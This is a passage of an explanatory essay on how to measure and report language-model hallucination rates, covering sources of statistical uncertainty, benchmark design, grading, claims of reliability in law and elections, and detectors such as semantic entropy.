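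Newer cards also draw on real use, but often select difficult cases. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor on "challenging requests drawn from production". In an earlier addendum to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI said that it built such tests around cases its models did not yet handle well, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Both tests concern unsafe replies, not factual errors, but the selection has the same effect as the difficulty filter in AA-Omniscience. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview instead covers separate tests for errors of fact and errors about the user's input, along with resistance to false premises.

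### Where the uncertainty comes from

Whichever design testers choose, another set of equally good questions would have given a slightly different score. So would other wordings, other runs and other dates. The variances from independent causes add up. If a tester asks n questions in w wordings on d dates, with r runs each time, then roughly

variance of the score = Q/n + W/w + D/d + R/(n × w × d × r)

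Q is the variance between easy and hard questions. W and D measure how much changing the wording or the date shifts the whole score, and R is the variance between runs of the same prompt. This simplifies a formula from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). The original formula has no term for date, but it includes others, such as terms for graders and for wordings that affect only some questions.

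Adding questions reduces the first and last terms of the formula but not the error from wording. Adding runs reduces only the last term. A tester with 100,000 questions, one wording and one grader can therefore report a tiny margin of error around a score that a different prompt would have changed. Messing demonstrated this with a simulation based on real ratings of chatbot answers. As the sample grew to 2,000, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result of one particular setup.

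The share of variance from each source depends on the test. With four sensible wordings of MMLU, Messing attributes about 80% of the variance of the average score to the questions and less than 3% to the wording. A fifth wording did not tell the models to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off. Marking those replies wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%.

*Brittlebench* (2026) similarly separates the effects of question difficulty, wording and run. By Messing's account, it found that harmless changes to the prompt explain nearly half of the variance in performance. This is compatible with Messing's own result because *Brittlebench* measures whether each answer is right, while Messing looks at the average over the whole test, where changes in opposite directions mostly cancel, as they did for Ganesh and colleagues.

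The date is the hardest part to isolate, because testers need to ask the same questions again. Suzgun and colleagues asked new ones every day. GPT-5's daily score had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, which they describe as relatively high variability. But a model that is right 85% of the time, on 150 new questions a day, should have a standard deviation of

√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 150) ≈ 2.9 percentage points

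The new questions account for all of it, so there is no sign that GPT-5 itself had good and bad days.

### Why repeated runs can't replace more questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example that is easy to follow through. Suppose a model's chance of being right is spread evenly across the questions, from 0% on the hardest to 100% on the easiest. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the variance between runs averages 1/6. With these numbers, the margin of error (the distance from the score to either end of its 95% interval) works out as follows:

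| Questions | Runs of each | Total answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ±6.2 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±5.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |

Repeating a question improves the estimate of how the model does on that question, but not on questions the testers didn't ask. A thousand answers to a thousand questions therefore give a much more precise estimate of the overall error rate than a thousand answers to a hundred questions. With only a hundred questions, even unlimited repeats can't get the margin of error below 5.7 points.

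This example favors repeating questions, because the model could get many of them right or wrong on any given run. Repeats help less when a model is more consistent. On MMLU, Messing found that running every question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same budget mainly to add more questions.

In RIKER's tests with the shortest documents, Qwen3-Next-80B invented answers to 40.9% of the probes, which put it among the worse of the leading models. With longer documents, which are normally harder, its rate was only 9.6%. The 40.9% figure comes from 11 probes, each run eight times. If the 88 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way. If the model tends to treat a given probe the same way every time, the margin is closer to 29 points. Roig suspected that the small number of probes explained the odd result. When he tested the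 model on four new sets of 150 probes, it invented answers to 20%. (The paper gives two different document lengths for this follow-up, but the number of tokens used matches the shorter one.) A drop from 41% to 20% would be very surprising if the margin were 10 points, but not if it were 29.

Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and found that the index had a standard deviation below 0.005. They must mean on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0.005 equals half a point on the published scale, because changing a single answer moves the published index by more than 0.005. This variation is small enough to justify their decision to run each model only once. But all ten runs used the same 6,000 questions, so the standard deviation measures only variation between runs. For Claude Opus 4.1, the top model at the time, the choice of questions adds a standard error of about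 1.1 points to its index of 4.8.

For a single topic the uncertainty is much larger. The questions cover 42 topics, an average of about 143 each. A model that gets 39% right on such a topic has a margin of

1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 143) ≈ 8 percentage points

either way, so its true accuracy could plausibly be 31% or 47%. The hallucination rate for a topic is less certain still, because it leaves out the questions the model got right. For Grok 4, which also scored 39% overall and had a hallucination rate of 64%, about 87 questions per topic would remain, and the margin would be 10 points. Even a model that was equally good at everything would typically score about 18 points higher on its luckiest topic than on its unluckiest. Someone who picks a model because it did well in one topic may be paying for luck.

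NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Which one matters depends on what the tester wants to find out. A museum that wants a chatbot to answer a fixed list of 50 visitor questions needs to know only its accuracy on those 50, which it can measure with repeated runs. Most people who quote a hallucination rate mean the rate on the wider set. Messing notes that many published margins of error cover only the variation between repeated runs, and quotes OpenAI's warning that its method "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

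Repeated runs also help more in paired comparisons of two models. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that similar models do badly on the same questions, so run noise makes up more of the uncertainty in the difference between their scores. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two models that each solve about half would need to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if only their total scores were compared. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to about 8 points, and averaging over repeated runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

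### Questions that come in groups

The usual margin of error assumes that each question is a separate draw. Many tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several answers wrong at once. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction from survey research:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

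Here m is the average number of questions in a group, and ρ (rho) is how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. With ten questions per passage and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 1,000 questions are as informative as about 180 independent ones.

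Miller calculated the margins for Anthropic's models on three well-known tests with and without allowing for groups. The last column follows from his ratios:

| Test | Questions | Groups | True margin ÷ usual margin | Worth, in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (math in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

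DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but measures a model's accuracy less precisely.

The correction is useful for checking the Hindi result. The 79.3% comes from 2,100 answers, which would give a margin of error of 1.7 points if they were independent. But they are six chatbots' answers to 350 questions, based on at most 210 articles. If the answers about each article were either all right or all wrong, the margin would be 5.5 points. The true margin is somewhere in between. Even with the larger margin, the gap of almost ten points between Hindi and the next-lowest service would be about 2.7 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the order of the other five services could easily be.

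AA-Omniscience may have the same problem on a smaller scale. If several of its questions came from one legal code or software manual, the eight-point margin for a topic is too small.

### When a test finds no errors

The usual formula for the margin of error doesn't work when a model makes no mistakes on a test. It gives a margin of zero even if the test had only ten questions, though a model that answers ten questions correctly can still get others wrong.

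A better approach is to ask how high the error rate could be without making a clean result implausible. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent checks is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), so pn is about −ln 0.05, which is 3.0, and therefore

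p ≈ 3/n

| Independent checks without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (the rule gives 30%) |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions about their own field and finds no mistakes has learned that it is probably wrong less than 15% of the time, which is a much weaker conclusion than most people would draw. With one error in n answers, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so one mistake in 100 answers is compatible with an error rate of nearly 5%.

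Whether the attempts are independent matters as much as how many there are. In Roig's smallest test, GLM-4.5 gave no invented answers in 88 attempts, so the rule gives an upper limit of 3/88, or 3.4%. But the attempts were eight runs of 11 probes. If a probe gets much the same response on every run, the effective n is closer to 11 and the limit is about 24%. The model's rate was 2% in the follow-up with new probes and 8% with longer documents.

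That limit applies only to checks like the ones in the test. Finding no errors on short leases does not limit the error rate on long ones, and a grader can produce a clean record simply by missing errors. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution to the alignment section: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

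## Whether a model can be called reliable in a subject area

A company that sells a chatbot to lawyers would like to say something simple, such as "our system is wrong at most 2% of the time in law". A test can show that the system was wrong on 2% of the test's questions. Getting from there to the company's sentence takes an argument with six premises:

- Law is a defined population of questions.
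- The test questions are a fair sample of what users ask.
- The test's wordings resemble users' wordings.
- The grading is sound.
- The tested system is the one people use.
- The system stays the same for as long as the claim is supposed to hold, and so does the law.

If a premise fails, the 2% figure may still describe the test accurately, but a lawyer can't use it to predict how often the chatbot will be wrong.

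### What counts as law

A model could answer one kind of legal question well and others badly. A tenant might ask about a deposit, a solicitor might ask about an appeal deadline, and someone else might ask which county contained the 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas case. The farm question is an example from the grading instructions for AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test by Jackson and colleagues. Even within US case law, general models' hallucinations vary between courts and between periods, according to research cited in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026).

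The choice of subject also affects which system looks best. When Jackson and colleagues published their results in November 2025, models from three companies led the six domains:

| Domain | Highest index |
|---|---|
| Law | Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) |
| Software engineering | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Humanities and social sciences | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Business | GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) |
| Health | Grok 4 (xAI) |
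| Science, engineering and mathematics | Grok 4 |

AA-Omniscience concludes that people should choose a model for its performance in their own field. The advice is sensible, but the table supports it less well than it appears to. The three models that led the domains were also the only ones with an overall index above zero, so the overall ranking had already picked out the best candidates for every field. The domains average about 1,000 questions each, which gives a model like Opus 4.1 a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so a narrow lead in one domain could be luck. The differences lower down the ranking are more striking, with Grok 4 Fast seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

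To lead in law on this test, a model must recall short, exact facts without search, mostly from English-speaking countries, and abstain when unsure. A firm that wants summaries of contracts would need a different test. It also can't assume that a model trained on legal text will be more reliable, since the one in *PhantomBench* invented more than its general base model did.

The company can satisfy this premise fairly easily if it is willing to make a narrower claim. For example, "questions that tenants in England ask about deposits, repairs and eviction" describes a population, and a tester can decide whether a given question belongs to it, which nobody can do reliably for "law".

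### The mix of questions

Suppose a system is wrong on 2% of common questions and 40% of obscure ones. If q is the share of obscure questions, then

error rate = 0.02 × (1 − q) + 0.40 × q

The error rate is 5.8% with nine common questions for every obscure one and 21% with an even mix. The system is the same in both cases, and a company could report either figure from a correctly run test. A claim of "at most 10%" would be true as long as no more than about 21% of the questions were obscure.

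The mix can also reverse a comparison. Here system B is worse on common questions (5% wrong) but better on obscure ones (20% wrong):

| Share of obscure questions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 40% | 20% |

A and B perform equally well when about 13% of the questions are obscure. A law firm whose staff look up the easy points themselves and give the chatbot only the hard ones should probably buy B, even if A scores higher on a test that matches the general public's questions.

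A company can justify this premise in two ways. It can draw a random sample from the questions its users have asked. If it has no users yet, it can publish the error rate for each type of question and let buyers weight those rates by their own mix of questions. A single error rate that holds for every possible mix would have to be the highest one, 40%, which would be true but of little use.

CitizenQuery-UK, a large test of questions about British public services, does not reflect how often people ask each question. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the government's website, and had a language model write nine questions with answers for each page. After cleaning, 22,066 pairs remained. They say that the uneven spread across topics reflects the structure of gov.uk "rather than sampling bias". For a claim about users,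 though, following the site's structure is a sampling bias, because a page that hardly anyone visits gets nine questions, the same number as a page about a benefit that millions of people claim. Weighting the pages by their number of visitors would be an easy improvement, although people who ask a chatbot may have different problems from people who use the website.

### Whose words

Majithia and colleagues took more care over wording. They modelled the style of their questions on online forum posts, mainly from Reddit, because questions written by a model tend to be tidier than real ones. They also gave each question an imagined asker with a specified age group, education level and UK nation. However, each is a single question, and people with a benefits problem often need several attempts to explain it.

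A test of US election information shows that the form of a question matters even when the underlying fact is the same. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six AI models in June 2026 with questions about ten states. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on mail ballots, but officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When a question asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the four digits, and only four of those nine explained the signature check.

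A tester who asked only the direct question would find that the models mostly stated the rule correctly, but a voter who doesn't know the rule exists can't ask about it directly.

As with Hindi news, accuracy also varied by language. In English, 71% of the answers to practical questions were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. But when de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims, such as tampering with voter rolls, the models refuted the claims 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish. Fact-checkers and journalists have written much more about famous election rumors than about how to correct a signature in Arizona. Someone impressed by a chatbot's answers about the rumors could easily trust it too much on practical questions.

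The surest way to test a model on the wording people use is to take questions in their own words. If that isn't possible, testers can ask each question in several ways, as Anthropic did for the 2026 midterms with over 200 prompts in three variations each. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a web search on 95% of these questions, but searching, though helpful, doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In the Institute's test, which used other questions, the same model answered 64% of the English ones accurately and completely.

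### What the grader counts

Two studies of chatbots and US elections in 2026 support five quite different headlines:

| What counts as a failure | Share of election answers |
|---|---|
| Verifiably inaccurate (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, English) | 6% |
| Inaccurate or outdated (same answers) | 12% |
| Inaccurate, outdated, incomplete or unclear (same answers) | 29% |
| At least one factual error (Forum AI) | nearly 36% |
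| Failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources (Forum AI) | 90% |

The last two figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), which reports on four chatbots and a different set of questions, so the gap between the studies has several causes. The first three rows describe the same 900 answers, so their figures differ only because the definition does.

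A claim that a model is reliable in a subject area needs to define "wrong". No single definition is obviously right, so the choice should depend on the harm that users want to avoid. Researchers assessing answers about voting, for example, used "incomplete" for answers that were correct at their core but could still lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. Such answers matter to a voter, since an omitted deadline can be as bad as a false one.

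CitizenQuery-UK has a more technical problem. The grading model first splits the reference answer into K facts and the tested model's answer into separate claims. It then counts the claims that the reference supports, S, and calculates

precision = S ÷ number of claims

recall = S ÷ K, or 1 if that is smaller

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.87, and made about 17 more claims per answer than the reference had facts. Reference answers average about 80 words, so they can't contain many more than ten facts each. If one contained ten, Haiku would make about 27 claims. Even with perfect recall, a score of 0.87 requires a precision of 0.77, so those ten facts would have to support about 21 separate claims. Some claims may repeat one another, but the researchers found little overlap when they checked. The most likely explanation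 is that the grader accepted claims that the reference didn't contain.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model and one of the 11 tested, graded the answers. The researchers warn that it may favor its own. The errors publicized by the Open Data Institute, the British nonprofit behind the project, include this model's answer that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate always requires a court order.

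The spread of the scores is more informative than the averages. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but a mean of only 0.81. If every answer scored either 0.96 or zero, about 15% would have to be zeros, and the standard deviation would be 0.34, close to the reported 0.33. Apparently, most of its answers were excellent and roughly one in seven failed almost completely. By the same calculation, Haiku failed only about one time in 18, even though its median was lower. The better choice between the two therefore depends on whether a user cares more about the quality of a typical answer or about avoiding failures.

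The same calculation gives 15–16% for all four ChatGPT models, from GPT-4o to 5.2, though they differ a good deal in ability. The ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500 questions, while the other models answered 7,355. It would be odd for such different models to fail equally often, so some of these zeros may come from the sample or from how the grader treated their answers.

In law, a grader often checks whether a cited case or statute exists by looking it up in a reference collection. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, a 2026 paper, argues that the coverage of this collection determines the reported hallucination rate. If h is the true share of invented citations and c is the share of real ones that the collection contains, then

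reported rate = h + (1 − h) × (1 − c)

If a model invents 2% of its citations and a checker counts every citation missing from a reference collection as invented, the reported rate will be about 3% with a collection that covers 99% of the real citations and almost 12% with one that covers 90%. In the second case, most of the citations counted as invented would be real.

Grading answers well takes a lot of work, but it can be done. For the election test, the researchers wrote full reference answers from official sources, had seven analysts mark the responses with a language model's help, and re-marked a sample of 300. Reference answers also need a date. Majithia and colleagues expect theirs to become outdated almost as soon as they release them, because gov.uk changes constantly.

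### The system people use

Voters use apps and websites, but five of the six models in the Institute's test answered through developer interfaces, which may lack the system prompts, filters and election safeguards of the consumer products. Proof News found that one Claude model gave three different answers depending on the interface. It also reported that Anthropic and Meta had said the developer versions did not include their chatbots' election safeguards.

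The sixth model, Meta's Muse Spark, had no comparable developer interface, so the analysts typed every question into the Meta AI chatbot by hand. It had the lowest accuracy in English, 61%, compared with 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But it was the only one tested in the form that voters use, so part of the gap could come from the chatbot product rather than the model itself. De la Fuente and colleagues say that Meta's results aren't directly comparable with the others.

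A consumer version will give worse answers than the published rate suggests if it searches the web less often than the developer version did in the test. The researchers switched on web search for every model, but a chatbot in ordinary use may answer without searching. Only about a third of the answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were.

A tester can make sure this premise holds by testing the actual product with the settings that users have. This is slow for outside testers, who may have to type in the questions, but a company testing its own product doesn't have that excuse.

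Nobody can guarantee in advance that a hosted system will stay the same. Providers sometimes change one without telling its users, and they also deliberately change how it handles election questions. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers in two rounds. Between the rounds, in February 2026, Google began to show only links for election questions in incognito mode, according to CyberScoop. The error rate for written answers in that mode would fall to zero without any improvement in the model. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would display voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works from the fall. The June results may therefore be a poor guide to what ChatGPT's users saw in October.

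Some answers were outdated because the law had changed. Arizona moved its 2026 primary from August to July, but Muse Spark still gave the August date. In 2025, a court changed Pennsylvania's rule on whether to reject mail ballots with a missing or wrong date, and every model gave an outdated answer about it in at least one language. Four questions about changed laws, out of 150 questions in total, accounted for about a tenth of all the inaccurate and outdated answers.

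The researchers chose the ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and they warn against treating the results as a national average. Even among these states, the share of inaccurate or outdated answers ranged from 7% for Georgia to 28% for Ohio.

### Claims made in advertisements

Companies had marketed AI tools for legal research as free of hallucinations when a Stanford team, Magesh and colleagues, tested several of them. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) gives the main results, and the last two columns follow from them:

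| System | Accurate | Hallucinated | Neither | Hallucinated, of the first two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 43% | 8% | 47% |

The Westlaw and Lexis products both search a legal database before they answer, and both hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Westlaw's improvement came mostly from giving more answers that were neither accurate nor hallucinated. Among its remaining answers, it was wrong nearly as often as GPT-4. The Lexis product was clearly better, but it still had an error rate of 17%.

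Later papers describe these errors differently. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) calls them fabricated citations, while *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* refers to incorrect or misgrounded answers (a misgrounded answer cites a source that doesn't support it). The broader description appears to be right. A lawyer can expose an invented case by looking up the citation, but has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the answer. A company could therefore truthfully promise that every citation leads to a real document and still sell a tool that is often wrong about the law.

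These figures describe versions of the products that the companies may have since replaced, so they shouldn't be quoted as current error rates. Problems have continued in the courts. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* points to incidents reported in 2026 in which court filings or proposed orders contained inaccurate or fictitious citations, and *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) cites a tracker of sanctions for AI hallucinations in legal cases. But we can't tell from these incidents whether the error rate has gone up or down, because we don't know how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or which tools they used.

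A claim with a specific number can be just as hard to assess. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below 1 in 100,000 (the same number) for "severe" ones. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General's office announced a settlement. Its investigation had found that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were supplying the company with patient data in real time.

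Under the 3/n rule, supporting the claimed limit of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 independent checks with no severe errors. If a clinician needed two minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, this would take 10,000 hours. The clinicians would also have to catch every severe error, because if they missed half of them, the true rate could be twice the limit.

The error rate is also unclear without a unit. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 severe errors in total, but one per 100,000 statements would mean about 2,700 if each summary made 50 statements. Hospitals would also need to know what made an error "severe".

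The settlement dealt with this kind of gap. According to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024), Pieces must clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have a third party substantiate them, and the agreement ends automatically after five years. It is therefore still in force unless it has been changed. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it believed its error rate was accurate, Healthcare Dive reports, and the settlement involved no payment. The case is a good example of an unsupported claim, but it doesn't establish the true error rate.

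### The insurer's reply

A chatbot's error rate might seem useful even if no one can say which answers will be wrong or why, because insurers rely on accident rates in the same way. They can't say which drivers will crash next year, and they don't need to know why a particular driver will brake too late. If 100,000 drivers each have a 5% chance of an accident, the insurer can expect 5,000 accidents, and the actual number will almost always be within about 140 of that.

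In principle, a model can be called reliable in a subject area even if no one can predict its individual errors or explain what causes them, because its overall error rate can still be sound. On AA-Omniscience, the totals hardly changed when the testers repeated the same questions. Requiring that a model be understood before it is called reliable would also rule out most of medicine. If a hospital knows that a tool makes a certain kind of mistake in 1% of cases, it can plan for that by adding a second check or deciding not to use the tool.

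Insurers also work hard to make their rates apply. They sort drivers into classes, define what counts as an accident, and ask about the car and how the customer uses it. A policy typically lasts a year, after which they can set a new price. These practices closely match the six premises, so the analogy supports narrow, dated claims but not a claim like "wrong at most 2% of the time in law".

The comparison with drivers is weakest when errors are shared, because a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, while one driver's crash doesn't usually make other drivers crash. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot with a 5.8% error rate about voting, and their questions divide evenly among 20 topics. If errors are independent from one answer to the next, about 580 people will get a wrong answer, give or take 50. Suppose instead that the chatbot is either always right or always wrong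 on each topic, with an independent 5.8% chance of being wrong. The expected number is still 580, but there is a 30% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 32% chance that at least 1,000 people do.

Insurers face this problem with floods and hurricanes, so they avoid insuring only houses on the same river. Using several chatbots would help less than one might hope, since all six models got the Pennsylvania rule wrong in at least one language. The overall error rate can still be accurate, but someone responsible for many users should also ask for the rate on each important topic.

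### A claim that would pass

Imagine a housing charity whose website has a chatbot for tenants. It could make the following claim (the charity and its figures are invented):

> From 1 to 30 November 2026, our chatbot gave a wrong answer to at most 4% of the questions that tenants in England asked it about deposits, repairs and eviction. An answer is wrong if following it could make a tenant lose money, miss a deadline or lose a legal right. The chatbot declined to answer a further 11%.

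The charity drew 1,000 conversations at random from its November records and had housing advisers mark the first question and answer in each. The questions have the right mix and wording because they are the users' own, and the answers come from the system those users had. Taking one question per conversation keeps a single confused exchange from counting several times.

| Premise | What the charity did |
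|---|---|
| Defined population | Named the country, the topics and the month |
| Representative questions and wordings | Sampled its own records at random |
| Sound grading | Two advisers marked each answer against the law on that day, and a third settled disagreements |
| Same system | Marked the answers that tenants had received |
| No change | Limited the claim to November |

The advisers found 24 wrong answers, or 2.4%. Allowing for chance, the true rate in November could have been as high as 3.4%. To estimate how many errors the advisers missed, the charity mixed in 100 deliberately wrong answers. The advisers caught 90 of them. Dividing 3.4% by 0.9 gives about 3.8%, so "at most 4%" is slightly higher than necessary.

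A charity that hasn't launched its chatbot has no records to sample, so it would first need to run a trial with real tenants. The method also requires permission to read people's conversations, and it suits the organization that runs the chatbot much better than outside researchers. Those researchers can still check the grading if the charity lets them mark some of the same answers.

The charity can extend its November claim to December and later months as long as it uses the same snapshot, instructions and documents and the housing law doesn't change. A hosted system may change without notice, however, so the charity should keep checking. Small checks can easily miss a rise in errors. Suppose advisers mark 100 answers a week and raise the alarm if they find six or more wrong. At the November error rate, they would raise a false alarm about one week in 28. If the rate doubled, they would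 raise the alarm in only about one week in three. At the doubled rate, a fresh sample of 1,000 would typically contain 48 errors instead of 24, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, but by then tenants would have received another month of answers.

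## Spotting which individual answers are wrong

The housing charity in the last example would know that about 24 in every 1,000 of its chatbot's answers were wrong, but not which ones. Its advisers can't read every answer, so they would need a detector, a program that scores how likely each answer is to be wrong. They could then read the answers with the highest scores first.

Detectors use three main signals: the confidence the model states, the variation among its repeated answers, and the numbers inside the model as it processes the question. Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

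### Semantic entropy, step by step

The detector that Farquhar and colleagues developed uses repeated answers. Their question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib makes a good example, here with invented results:

1. The software asks the model the same question ten times at a temperature of 1, changing only the random seed.
2. A second language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital. Suppose six answers mean KRAS G12C and four mean KRAS G12D.
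3. The software estimates the probability of each meaning. The simplest estimate is its share of the answers, here 0.6 and 0.4. If the model's token probabilities are available, the software can use those instead.
4. It computes the entropy of these probabilities, a standard measure of how spread out they are.

If p is the probability of a group, then

semantic entropy = −(the sum of p × ln p over all groups)

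For the 6/4 split, the entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

| Meanings among ten answers | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.67 |
| 5, 3 and 2 | 1.03 |
| All different | 2.30 |

The calculation doesn't use the right answer. Six correct answers and four wrong ones give the same 0.67 as four correct and six wrong, so a high value flags the question as risky but doesn't identify the better answer. Ten identical answers give zero whether they are right or wrong. Ten samples can also miss variation. A model that gives a different answer 10% of the time will produce ten matching answers in about 35% of cases (0.9^10).

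The grouping step requires judgment. One test question asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998, so the software put them in separate groups and flagged the answer as a likely confabulation, though few people would care about the difference.

Li and Du (2026) point out in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that the order of the answers can also change the entropy. To save time, the software compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. Suppose the second model treats "October 1998" as equivalent to both "1 October 1998" and "1998", but doesn't treat those two as equivalent to each other. If "October 1998" comes first, all three answers join one group and the entropy is zero. If the full date comes first, the bare year forms its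 own group and the entropy is 0.64. Li and Du instead let an answer belong partly to several groups.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with five sets of 400 questions on trivia, biology, general knowledge and simple math. They withheld the passages that some of the questions came with, because the models otherwise made too few errors to study. Averaged over all 30 combinations, the results were:

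| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Ordinary entropy, which also counts differences in wording | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal numbers | 0.687 |

The researchers also adapted the method to biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 moderately well-known people. The software split each biography into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and asked GPT-4 those questions again. On 150 claims, the method again beat asking the model to check itself, except when the system discarded at least the most doubtful fifth of the claims.

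An AUROC of 0.79 is clearly better than chance, but it leaves the charity's advisers with a lot of work. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and the charity sets the detector to flag 10% of right answers. It would then catch about 44% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 answers with 24 errors, it would flag about 11 wrong answers and 98 right ones, and miss 13 errors. The advisers would find about four times as many errors as they would in the same number of randomly chosen answers, but about nine in ten flagged answers would be right.

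The models tested are all several generations old, and asking a model about its own answer worked better in larger models, so the ranking could easily be different today. The 0.79 score also covers every kind of wrong answer, including persistent errors that semantic entropy can't detect. Farquhar and colleagues infer from the high score that arbitrary errors made up a large part of the total. That seems right for those models, but they didn't measure the share directly.

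### The errors that detectors miss

Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using the same two small open models and error labels as before. Seven of the detectors rely on some measure of uncertainty. The "share" columns below divide up the wrongly answered questions, and the "missed" columns give the average proportion that the seven detectors failed to flag:

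| Result across all wordings and settings | Share, answer-only | Missed | Share, "I don't know" allowed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never right, never unsure | 36% | 34.2% | 4% | 50.4% |
| Right at least once | 62% | 35.6% | 64% | 35.9% |
| Never right, unsure at least once | 2% | 22.9% | 32% | 30.8% |

The persistent errors in the first row are broadly defined. The model was wrong every time, but its wrong answers may have differed. Once the labels took account of an instruction that allowed "I don't know", the detectors missed half of these errors.

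The detectors saw only the original question in both cases, so these results don't show that allowing models to admit ignorance makes detectors worse. If we weight the miss rates by the shares, the detectors missed 34.8% of all the wrong answers under either set of labels. The extra instruction only relabeled the same errors, and the few that stayed in the first row were evidently the hardest to detect.

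Kim and colleagues classify the cases in the third row as expressed uncertainty, not hallucinations, so they count it as a failure when a detector gives those cases high scores. But users can still get a confident wrong answer to the original question in such cases, and they would want a warning.

The 50.4% miss rate is an average across seven very different detectors, with a standard deviation of 33.5 points. A detector one standard deviation better than average would miss 17% of wrong answers, and one standard deviation worse would miss 84%. The standard error of the average is about 13 points, so the average is a poor guide to how any other detector would perform. Judging a detector also requires its false alarm rate, because a detector that flagged every answer would miss nothing.

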